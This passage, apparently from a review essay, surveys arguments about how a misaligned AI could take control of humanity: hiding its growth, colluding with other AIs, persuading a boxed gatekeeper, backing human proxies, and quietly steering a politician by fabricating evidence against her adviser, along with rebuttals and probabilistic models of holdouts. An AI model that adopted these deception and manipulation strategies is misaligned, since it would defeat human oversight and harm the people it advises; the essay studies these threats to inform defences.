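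Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* takes the case for cooperation further. It argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, because they already build data centres, expand power supplies and connect AI to weapons without any AI forcing them to. An AI might still gain a great deal of power over people through cooperation. Bales notes that critics accuse international lenders and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to control other countries.

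The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks why AIs and humans might fight even though a deal would avoid the losses of war. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which each side compares the share of resources it would get in a deal with what it expects to get by fighting. For example, suppose AIs and humans are dividing 100 units, the AIs would win a war with 60% probability, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. On average, war would leave the AIs with 50 units and the humans with 30. Any deal that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 units, and the humans the rest, is at least as good for both sides as fighting.

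The sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 80% and the humans put it at 50%, the AIs will demand at least 70 units and the humans will give up at most 60. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent.

A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose everyone agrees that the AIs have a 60% chance of winning today and will have a 95% chance next year. Whatever the AIs promise now, next year they could insist on at least 85 units, leaving the humans with 15 or less. The humans can expect 30 units if they fight today, so they may attack first. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving, which is roughly what Bostrom's AI does in the covert phase.

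Goldstein adds that human enemies sometimes limit their wars by respecting borders or sparing cities and civilians. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, which would make it harder for both sides to settle on similar limits.

### When people have nothing to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The weaker country does the work at which its disadvantage is smallest, so the stronger one can concentrate on what it does best.

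The principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which became far less numerous after the car even though some people still keep them for pleasure. Wages could fall below the cost of food. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares paying a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight with trying to get $77 from a billionaire by selling him a biscuit. The billionaire may like the biscuit, but he can buy one for much less. The principle also assumes that each side keeps its own property, but a strong enough AI could take humans' land.

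How convincing this is depends on how capable the AI is. In Bales's Goldilocks zone, the middle range of capability, an AI is strong enough to gain power over people but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. That gives it a reason to control people, but also a reason to trade with them, and Bales leaves open which it would choose. A more capable AI would have little reason to do either.

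Some systems will probably pass through this range if AI improves gradually, but they might skip it if AI improves in large jumps. Bales also mentions that an AI with uneven abilities might be good enough at strategy to seize power but still need people for other work. He thinks an AI that outgrew the range might leave people alone again, especially if its goals were modest.

An AI with sweeping goals might not leave people alone, since it could want the resources they live on. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. Even when trade no longer protected people, such an AI might decide that taking Earth was not worth the risk if they kept weapons that could survive a first attack and do serious damage in return. Goldstein limits his model to AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks a side loses less from conflict as it becomes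 vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills.

### AIs that check one another

Other AIs might help people deter a hostile AI. In *Contemplating artificial intelligence*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) wants many kinds of AI, varied enough to hold one another accountable, with humans also taking part. An AI that tried to seize control would then face opponents about as capable as itself.

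Karnofsky accepts that such a balance is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new military technology. It fails if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. In that case, he thinks, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. The AIs would not need to be friends, just as European empires fought each other for centuries and still divided most of Africa between them.

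Karnofsky assumes this cooperation without arguing for it, and suggests only that AIs would have many ways to contact each other, such as email. But AIs that can exchange messages may still have no reason to trust each other, and one that revealed its plans to the wrong system could be caught. Goldstein thinks AIs could build collective action in steps, starting with strikes and shared funds, but people would be able to see some of those steps. The balance of power therefore seems most useful against one rogue system, and least useful if most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models with the same flaw.

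### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most confident case that humanity would lose a conflict with AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Bostrom, they have in mind an AI smarter than humanity as a whole. They compare the conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They expect the AI to think much faster than people, copy itself within minutes and discover technology that nobody can currently foresee.

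Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their analogy with Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. They are just as confident that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could make many copies of itself that worked around the clock towards one goal. That part of their case is closer to Karnofsky's.

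In this scenario too, the AI would use people early on. It might pay them to act for it, or blackmail them with stolen secrets. As evidence that an AI could raise money, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X that asked its audience for funds to hire a server and received more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donations. Later, control of infrastructure and robots would give an AI a more direct physical presence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would remain useful to it. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, states that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

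The chess analogy leaves out the starting position. Stockfish beats everyone from an equal start, but a decent club player could beat it if Stockfish began with only a king and two pawns. An AI would begin on computers that people own and can switch off. The cavalry analogy has a similar weakness, since the modern army already has its weapons and the factories that made them. Both analogies make it plausible that a superintelligence would win once it had comparable resources, but they are much weaker evidence that it could get those resources.

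The book tries to fill this gap with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes, starts a pandemic, becomes superintelligent and takes over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Book review* notes that the book presents the story as only one example of what could happen. Kraus, who is otherwise sympathetic to the worry, finds several of the story's assumptions implausible. He doubts that Sable's developers would do no real safety testing, that companies would adopt the system uncritically, that intelligence agencies would blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the pandemic.

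Kraus argues that people could stop a real AI at each of the obstacles Sable faces. Developers could take warning signs seriously and guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI models could monitor the more capable ones for signs of malice. He also doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the story. By the time a superintelligence existed, he adds, there might be billions of other capable AIs to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus answers that making those AIs safe may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that even imperfect success might prevent widespread collusion.

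Bales judges that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. This judgment also seems to fit the book, which makes a good case that people should not expect to win a war against a superintelligence that already has machines and factories, but a weaker case that an AI would get that far without anyone stopping it.

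### What the arguments assume about consent

None of these arguments requires most people to agree to anything. Bostrom's AI only needs the people who could switch it off to leave it running, and it deceives them into doing so. They have not consented to a takeover, because they don't know one is under way. If one of them found out in time and convinced the others, the plan might fail. After the covert phase, it makes no difference whether they or anyone else consents.

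Karnofsky's argument requires more from people, since some of them must actively help. It therefore depends partly on how well AIs can persuade and threaten people, even though its subject is force. Allies who are deceived or blackmailed have not consented, though an ally who understands the plan and accepts a sincere promise of better treatment may have. Karnofsky does not estimate how many people would refuse such an offer, or how many of those would warn the authorities. The much larger group of people who buy and deploy AI have agreed to use a service, but not to be ruled by it.

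The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe could hire people who agree to a job without knowing who is paying them or what the job is for. Under Bales's alternative of peaceful trade, people might know whom they were working for and accept every contract freely. But each person would have agreed only to their own contract, and an AI could gain power over humanity through millions of such contracts without anyone agreeing to that result.

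## Arguments that an AI could take control by persuasion

An AI that meant to use force would first have to deceive or recruit a few people, and persuasion might be enough for it to gain control without force. People already run the armies, laboratories and power stations, so an AI that controlled the right people could use all of these without seizing any of them. How persuasive it would have to be depends on whom it has to win over, which could be one person with a key, a few ambitious politicians, the officials who run a government, or much of the public.

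The most recent general case is Linch's (2026) *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article in Forethought's newsletter. Linch uses "persuasion" for a loose family of skills in manipulation and social influence, including lying, misleading people with carefully chosen truths, and appealing to their emotions or sense of identity. It also includes changing what people expect others to do, for example by making each general believe that the others support a coup. Linch excludes threats and bribes that take no skill, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone.

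Linch sorts human persuaders into three tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, and the very best, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton talking politics in person. Superhuman persuasion would be meaningfully better than the top tier in several important ways. It would not require hypnosis or a string of words that takes over the brain the way a software exploit takes over a program.

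Linch argues that AIs are already well within the human range at persuasion, could far exceed the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon. In Linch's view, superhuman persuasion would be central to many of the earliest and most probable routes to a takeover. Even without a takeover, it could leave people believing false things just when they had to manage the arrival of superhuman AI. Linch therefore ranks persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, whereas many people in AI safety treat it as one of many concerns.

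### One gatekeeper

The oldest version of the argument concerns an AI confined to an isolated computer, or "box", with one human guard who could let it out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, recalls that people kept proposing such boxes to him as a safety measure. The usual reply was that a superintelligence would persuade the guard to release it. One man answered that he could hardly imagine any words that would make him abandon a firm decision, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

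Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a box, promised to pay his opponent $10 if he kept the AI in the box for the whole conversation. Yudkowsky won, then won a second game, for $20, against someone who knew about the first and still thought nothing could persuade him. Later, people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get them to let him out. He played three of these games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

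Yudkowsky never published the conversations. Both players had to keep them secret, because he didn't want future sceptics to read them and say that they would have answered differently. He has revealed only that he used no clever trick and did not bribe anyone.

His three wins suggest that even a human persuader can change the minds of some people who say nothing could. They don't show how often a real guard would give in. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and those who gave in released nothing dangerous. The rules also barred the gatekeeper from consulting friends or a committee. A company could require two people to approve a release and limit how long either of them talked to the AI. But a real AI might find a careless janitor with a phone, and it might have months to work on its guards.

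Companies now sell AI systems to the public, so the head of an AI company may be a more realistic gatekeeper than a guard beside a sealed computer. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names these executives as the first and most obvious targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped create. An AI that won over one of them could reach almost a billion users through the company's chatbot and hide spyware in code the company's models write for customers. But the post uses the executives' public personalities to judge how easily they would yield, which is weak evidence. They also have boards, security staff and competitors who might notice the AI's influence.

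### A few ambitious people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mainly proposes that an AI could help a human proxy take over a country. The AI would back many proxies, give more help to those who made progress, and drop the rest. Human dictators have taken over countries without any AI, so this is possible. A proxy who became dictator could then order his subjects to build whatever the AI needed until it could do without people. The post presents this plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence would probably find a quicker way.

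The AI would not need a body to recruit its proxies. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), notes that criminals already use extortion, bribery and blackmail entirely over the internet. Elkus quotes him in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) to dispute the stories people build on this fact. Much of what Ord lists is coercion or payment rather than persuasion.

The post cites people who develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots and then wreck their own lives as evidence that recruits exist. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and that few of them would be much use in a bid for national power. A reader suggested a more plausible group. A likeable AI that wasn't especially clever might attract several talented people with different skills, who would trust one another because they all trusted it. Together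 they might charm a politician or discredit the AI's opponents. But the reader had noticed that the young technical professionals best suited to this work seemed unusually resistant to attachment to chatbots.

Opponents of the proxy argument compare gaining power to making money in an efficient stock market, where easy profits disappear because other traders spot them too. If there were an easy way to talk one's way into power, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learned to block it. A trick that works on one politician may also put the others on their guard, whereas a hacker can use the same flaw against every copy of a program until someone repairs it.

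Elkus makes a related objection, using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin relied on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that worked through people would also depend on their reports, and swindlers would try to cheat it. Elkus also points out that the people it tried to manipulate would have machines of their own. He admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories, but he objects that they treat human selfishness and irrationality only as a help to the AI, when both would also hinder it.

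*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that the market for power has failed many times. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have kept power until they died. Those dictators may just have had lucky timing, as Lenin did when a war gave him his opportunity after years of failure. But an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one, and AI itself might cause one by putting many people out of work. The post adds that dictators have tended to be unusually open about wanting power, and that Hitler and Lenin wrote down their plans years in advance. This suggests that ambition helps, although the post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail.

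Backing many proxies would make an AI less dependent on luck, but it would also make discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI backs 100 proxies, each with a 2% chance of gaining control of a country. If their chances were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each proxy also had a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, at least one would almost certainly expose it. The AI could lower that risk by hiding its aims from the proxies, who might think it was just a very good campaign adviser. But it would then have less control over them, because proxies who didn't know they were working for it could ignore its instructions once in office.

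Another reader asked what an AI would do with a country if it still needed people to run everything. One answer was that the AI would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. In that plan, the proxy would only have to keep listening to the AI's advice for a few years.

### Officials who take advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, imagines a politician whose best adviser is an AI system. The system outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, and it secretly wants her to believe certain false things. It can mislead her mostly by being useful, so the post rejects the usual picture of a persuasive AI as a brilliant salesman.

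At first the AI's advice is nearly always good. When she ignores its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping her recover. She learns to listen when it disagrees with her.

A decision-maker who takes advice from an AI system now has an incentive to trust it. If she checks every recommendation herself, she works more slowly than rivals who follow their own systems' advice. Her staff rely on the same system, so she would also have to argue with them whenever she doubted it.

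Meanwhile, she finds it harder to check anything, because the AI summarises her documents and decides which messages she sees first. It also drafts her staff's memos and helps to write the think-tank reports she reads, so six sources that seem independent may all depend on it. When she asks for evidence against its view, it gives her the weakest counterarguments.

Then the AI tells her that her longest-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is rarely in the office. A report with convincing graphs shows that his foreign-policy advice has usually been wrong, and she gets angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. The AI has fabricated some of this and amplified the rest. The claim surprises her, but many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be right. She stops trusting the one person who might have warned her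 about the AI. She has agreed to every step, but she didn't have the information she needed to consent.

The AI could mislead her without claiming anything absurd, and perhaps without lying, if it can choose which facts she sees. She has to be careful all the time, because the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, on the decisions that matter to it. Suppose it gives her 1,000 recommendations a year, of which five rest on false claims. If she picks 20 at random and investigates them thoroughly, she has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five. If she investigates 200, her chance rises to 67%, but she has probably lost much of the time the AI saved her. She would do better to concentrate on the recommendations that would most help a dishonest adviser, such as any that would remove a person able to oppose it.

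One reader of the post doubted that AI advisers would differ so much from human ones. The reader argued that technical experts often have agendas too and may exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived even though politicians sometimes trust experts too much or too little. The author replied that a human expert could not influence many other decision-makers at once, and that politicians still mostly decided for themselves whom to believe. An AI, the author argued, might advise the whole government and also control what each official read.

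The reader then accepted that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word because the danger came from the AI's competence at everything else. This seems right. An AI could follow every step of the plan with only ordinary skill at arguing, so a low score in a debating experiment would not be very reassuring. The argument depends much more on how capable AI advisers become and whether anyone else can check them.

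### Rival advisers

The politician could hear both sides if a competitor's AI were equally trusted and aimed to expose the first AI's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes this as a real reason for hope, but expresses doubt that it would be enough. The two AIs might collude even if they had different goals. The second might never see the files it would need to prove the first one wrong. If the AIs did argue in front of her, she might not know which to believe, so she might pick a favourite or dismiss the matter as a glitch. She might also stop trusting both and fall behind politicians who kept using theirs.

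The post compares the politician's position with past cases in which people kept false beliefs despite attempts to correct them, such as the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The executives are a poor comparison, because the false claim made them money. The politician has good reason to want the truth, because she loses a loyal colleague if she believes a lie about her adviser.

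A rival AI could probably help more against lies that people can check. If the first AI claims that the adviser skipped eleven meetings, the rival can point to the attendance records and a human can read them. But no record shows whether a treaty will fail within ten years, so the politician can only compare two forecasts that she doesn't fully understand. Most advice about long-term strategy, including strategy on AI, relies on forecasts like these.

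The post suggests ways to make exposure more likely. A government could give AIs with conflicting goals enough access to check each other, and avoid large shared memories through which copies of one system might coordinate. Outside researchers could test models for lies and publicise what they found. These measures are easier to take before everyone relies on the systems, because officials might later ask the AI whether to take them.

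### Whole populations

Persuading the public is a bigger task than persuading officials. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that religions have struggled to convert adults, because adults already hold competing beliefs, and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption. An AI might do better by giving people constant personal attention, and the post says people should be easier to convert to a god who answers their prayers.

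*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers what might happen even if no AI wanted power. It describes software that people could use to persuade one another. "Analysers" would identify which messages succeed with which audiences, "feeders" would choose the news people saw, and chatbots would talk to their targets directly. A "coach" would read someone's past conversations and tell the user what to say to them next. Political movements and governments would use these tools to win converts and keep existing followers. Kokotajlo expected the world to end up with fewer and more powerful ideologies, because the largest movements would have the most money and data.

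He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defences to improve as well, and people's collective ability to work out what is true to get somewhat worse but not collapse. He worried that even a modest decline would make it harder for societies to notice and solve problems, including the dangers of AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than making AI systems pursue the right goals.

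Kokotajlo also listed reasons why the balance might shift towards the persuaders, as it may have done with the printing press and radio. AI can learn much faster than past propagandists, who waited a long time for unclear signs of whether their methods had worked. Some strategies may succeed only after being refined on millions of similar people, which no human could do. Small advantages can also compound. He considered a tool that makes a message spread 10% better. If that advantage applied each time people passed the message on, after 20 rounds it would have reached nearly seven times as many people as an ordinary message with the same starting audience.

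That calculation leaves out the other side, which might have the same tool, and assumes that people are paying attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that getting attention is the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Study participants have agreed to read what the AI writes, but voters can stop reading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than skilled humans, yet Tadepalli found no sign of such an effect in election results. The difference in attention may explain why. So far, Kokotajlo's expectation of slow change looks more accurate than the more dramatic predictions. But an AI that people had already chosen as their adviser, or that ran their news feed, would have their attention from the start.

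### The coup that became a campaign

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) describes a takeover that involves persuading both officials and the public. He wrote the scenario with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. The ruler is a human, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain, who uses an unmonitored AI to make the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. The group's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AIs don't take over themselves.

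By the time the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain, the secret loyalties are in place. Some committee members think about grabbing more power, and the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The AI also helps persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into one. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and have their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's, but these weaker systems cannot detect its deception, and the rivals merely look envious to officials. The scenario attributes the rival AIs' failure to OpenBrain's lead of several months.

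The AI then advises nearly every ambitious person, but it gives the chief executive slightly better advice and sabotages his opponents at crucial moments. It also runs most social media feeds or writes their code, and it promotes favourable stories about him. One of his allies wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until the president is a figurehead.

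Kastner originally wrote a military coup. He explained in a comment that he replaced it because a superintelligence able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably also manage something less heavy-handed. According to a footnote to the scenario, even a coup run by a superintelligence might cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil and resistance. So he chose persuasion as the less disruptive of two methods that would both work. Because the AI in the story could still use force, through hidden backdoors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, the scenario is weaker evidence about an AI that could rely only on persuasion.

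Readers disagreed about whether such gentle manipulation could achieve so much. One doubted that subtle bias in social media feeds could raise a person's odds of becoming dictator more than about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. This reader didn't think TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, and expected any stronger interference to alert the people who were losing. The reader became more sympathetic to the idea after learning that the AI in the scenario is far better at politics than any human.

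Kastner replied that the AI might not have to be that good, because it would know what all the important people wanted and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. It would also be helping someone who was already rich and famous. Another reader noted that the exchange had not addressed how to get one particular official to do one particular thing. Plenty of research examines how to nudge large groups, but that is a different problem, and blackmail might be a better model for influencing an individual official.

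Voters and officials in the scenario prefer the chief executive, and many adore him. If a majority's agreement were enough to make a ruler legitimate, he would have a good claim to rule. But his AI chose much of what they know about him, and nobody has told them that the AI is his. Kastner notes that events would look the same from outside if the AI were using the chief executive and planned to discard him later.

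### How much better than humans could an AI be?

Persuasion may have a lower skill ceiling than chess, in which computers have far surpassed the human champions. Noughts and crosses has such a low ceiling that a careful child can draw every game against the best player in the world. With persuasion, people change their minds for reasons that are hard to observe, and they resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. Famous politicians have typically risen only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, so their careers are weak evidence of whether skill alone could repeat the feat. Sales staff depend heavily on finding willing customers and making many attempts.

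Evolution may also have brought humans close to the limit of persuasive ability. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that skill at persuasion has long affected how many children people had, while skill at mathematics hardly has. On this view, human brains are already good at persuasion, and AI should become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. The same process should have made people good at resisting persuasion.

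But evolution prepared people to persuade a few acquaintances face to face, not to talk to a million people at once and remember every conversation. Another reader suggested that an AI could simulate its target, try thousands of approaches on the simulation, and use the best one. A third objected that the cult leader Charles Manson had used drugs and power games, which no choice of arguments could reproduce, but had no real answer to the idea of testing whole situations in simulation. The hard part may be building the simulation, because someone's emails and posts might not reveal enough about how they would behave under pressure.

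An AI with many copies might not need each one to be more persuasive than the best humans. In the discussion of Kastner's scenario, one commenter argued that a single robot would have to be extraordinary to defeat the US Army, while a million robots would only have to be expert fighters. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because a million persuaders, unlike soldiers, would compete for the same people's attention. It fits advisers better, since a million officials could each have one. Every copy could be as good as the best human adviser and know what the others had learned.

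Linch is confident only that AIs' persuasive ability has reached the human range. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (October 2026), Linch placed AIs between the median person and the median professional once relationships, mass movements and other real-world persuasion were counted. In the December article, Linch still thinks AIs could become far more persuasive than the best humans. Linch wrote most of that article before new reports that AI was speeding up AI research. In an opening note that responds to those reports, Linch now considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive, or that anyone will deploy it, before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority.

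If automated research comes first, it could produce better robots and weapons as well as better persuaders, and an AI would then have less need for persuasion.

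## Whether human diversity would limit a persuasive AI

People want different things and trust different people, so an AI that relied on persuasion might never win over enough of them. A promise of wealth that tempts an investor may mean nothing to a monk, and a patriotic speech that works in Texas would fail in Iran. People who have never used a chatbot cannot have become attached to one. Some people would hold out whatever the AI tried, and they could still warn their neighbours, vote or try to shut it down. On this view, diversity protects humanity from persuasion much as genetic diversity stops one disease from killing a whole population.

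People often resist new technology. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of experts' predictions about AI, one contributor doubts that societies can adopt AI on a large scale without "significant pushback, regulation and selective refusal". That prediction is about ordinary AI products, but the same resistance would hinder a takeover.

People differ enough that no single message would persuade everyone, but an AI could send each person a different one. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that a company can't film hundreds of personalised adverts with the same celebrity, whereas a chatbot companion can adapt a message to the one person it is talking to. It can also do this in that person's own language. Experiments are needed to show how much tailoring helps. Whether diversity would limit a persuasive AI depends on how many people would resist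 everything it could try, and on what those people could do about it.

### Everyone, anyone, or enough people

A simple model of how much protection holdouts give assumes that each person holds out against the AI's persuasion with probability r, independently of everyone else. All the numbers here are invented.

If the AI needs all of n people to agree, its chance of success is (1 − r)^n, where r is the fraction of people who would hold out. If it needs 10,000 people and one in a thousand would hold out, its chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

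If the AI needs only one of k gatekeepers, it fails only when all of them hold out, so its chance of success is 1 − r^k, where r is each gatekeeper's chance of holding out. With 50 gatekeepers who each have a 95% chance of holding out, the AI has about a 92% chance of success. Even a poor persuader in this position is far more likely to succeed than a brilliant one that needs to convince all of 10,000 people.

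An AI might instead need the agreement of a set share of people, such as 60% of voters. If there are ten voters and each has a 35% chance of holding out, the AI has about a 75% chance of winning at least six. With 10,000 voters it is almost certain to succeed, because the share who agree will be very close to 65%. If the chance of holding out rises to 45%, the AI has about an even chance with ten voters and practically none with 10,000. In a large population, individual differences average out, and a modest change in the average can decide the result.

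A real plan would probably need several people with different jobs. Suppose it needs one person in each of 20 jobs, and there are 50 candidates for each job. The AI would have a 92% chance of filling any one job, but only about a 20% chance of filling all 20. With 200 candidates for each job, its chance of filling all 20 would be above 99%. A few irreplaceable people are therefore a better safeguard than many interchangeable ones.

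### What holdouts can do

The calculation for the 50 gatekeepers assumes that those who refuse keep quiet. Suppose the AI approaches them one at a time and stops when one agrees, but each person who refuses has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. The AI's chance of success falls from 92% to about 51%, or to about 21% if each refuser has a 20% chance of raising the alarm. Refusers therefore give much more protection if they can easily and safely report a strange approach. An AI could lower its risk of being reported by starting with requests so ordinary that nobody would think of reporting them.

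Someone an AI fails to persuade can restrain it only if he has the means to act. The people who are hardest for an AI to persuade may also be among the least able to stop it. A shepherd without a phone is hard for a chatbot to reach, but he can't switch off a data centre, and the engineers who could probably use AI all day. Even an engineer who refuses to cooperate achieves little if a colleague can reverse her decision an hour later.

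Holdouts may also become rarer over time. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI that found adults too hard to persuade could turn to children, as religions have done. That might take decades, but an AI already widely used as a tutor or companion might be able to wait.

### People who are easier to persuade

Human diversity includes people who are unusually easy to persuade. Suppose two guards each have a 50% chance of giving in. An AI that needs either guard succeeds 75% of the time, and an AI that needs both succeeds 25% of the time. If instead one guard never gives in and the other always does, their average resistance is the same, but an AI that needs either guard always succeeds and an AI that needs both always fails. In larger groups too, for a given average resistance, bigger differences between people help an AI that needs only one of them and hinder an AI that needs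 them all.

Burtell and Woodside describe the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with LaMDA, he came to believe that it was sentient, though nobody at Google had intended it to convince him of this. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine then went public. He did not help LaMDA gain any power, so his case is only weak evidence about a takeover, but it shows that some people who work closely with AI can still be persuaded by it.

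A company could screen candidates for sensitive jobs, which would remove some of the most persuadable. It would have to know which kinds of persuasion to screen for, though, because someone who resists flattery may give in to a good argument.

### When people share the same advisers

So far the model has treated each person's response as independent of everyone else's. This may be wrong if millions of people take advice from the same few AI systems. Suppose the 10,000 people who must all agree rely on one AI adviser, and it has a 10% chance of convincing all of them. The AI's chance of success is then at least 10%, instead of less than 1 in 20,000. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a politician's trusted adviser, which would be in this position if it advised all 10,000 people.

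Similar responses can also work against an AI. If the 50 gatekeepers would all give the same answer, the other 49 would refuse whenever the first did, so the AI's chance of persuading at least one drops from 92% to 5%.

People who consult AI from several companies may not get much more independent advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

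Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. Each applicant needed only one firm to say yes, like an AI looking for one gatekeeper. Every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms judged independently, the chance that all of them would reject a given applicant would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

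*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Spiro asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes he already knew. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

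By a standard formula, if n forecasters' errors have correlation c, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore about as useful as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three humans with a correlation of 0.2 are about as useful as 2.1. Spiro used models that are now old, and newer ones may differ, though Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect more accurate models to make more independent errors.

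Spiro then checked whether people had picked up the models' errors. He took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards those of the models, but he could explain this by the human forecasts becoming more accurate. This is only weak evidence that people are safe from shared errors. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, and the later forecasts date from early 2023, when people had barely had time to start relying on ChatGPT. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models, because they forecast much better than the models did.

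### Does AI make people think alike?

There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that the complexity of writing in Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts became less varied after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also had language models polish human texts, which reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50% but left most of the content intact. Lee's Korean-language article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people did creative work with AI.

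However, people can use similar words to express different ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to online machine-learning contests. Many of them contain a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes their results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel that was already popular among programmers. The wording of the code also became more similar, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems became more similar too.

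Burtch's explanation is that people leave details such as variable names to the AI but still choose the main method themselves, so the details converge while the methods stay varied. If people began to delegate the choice of method too, methods might converge.

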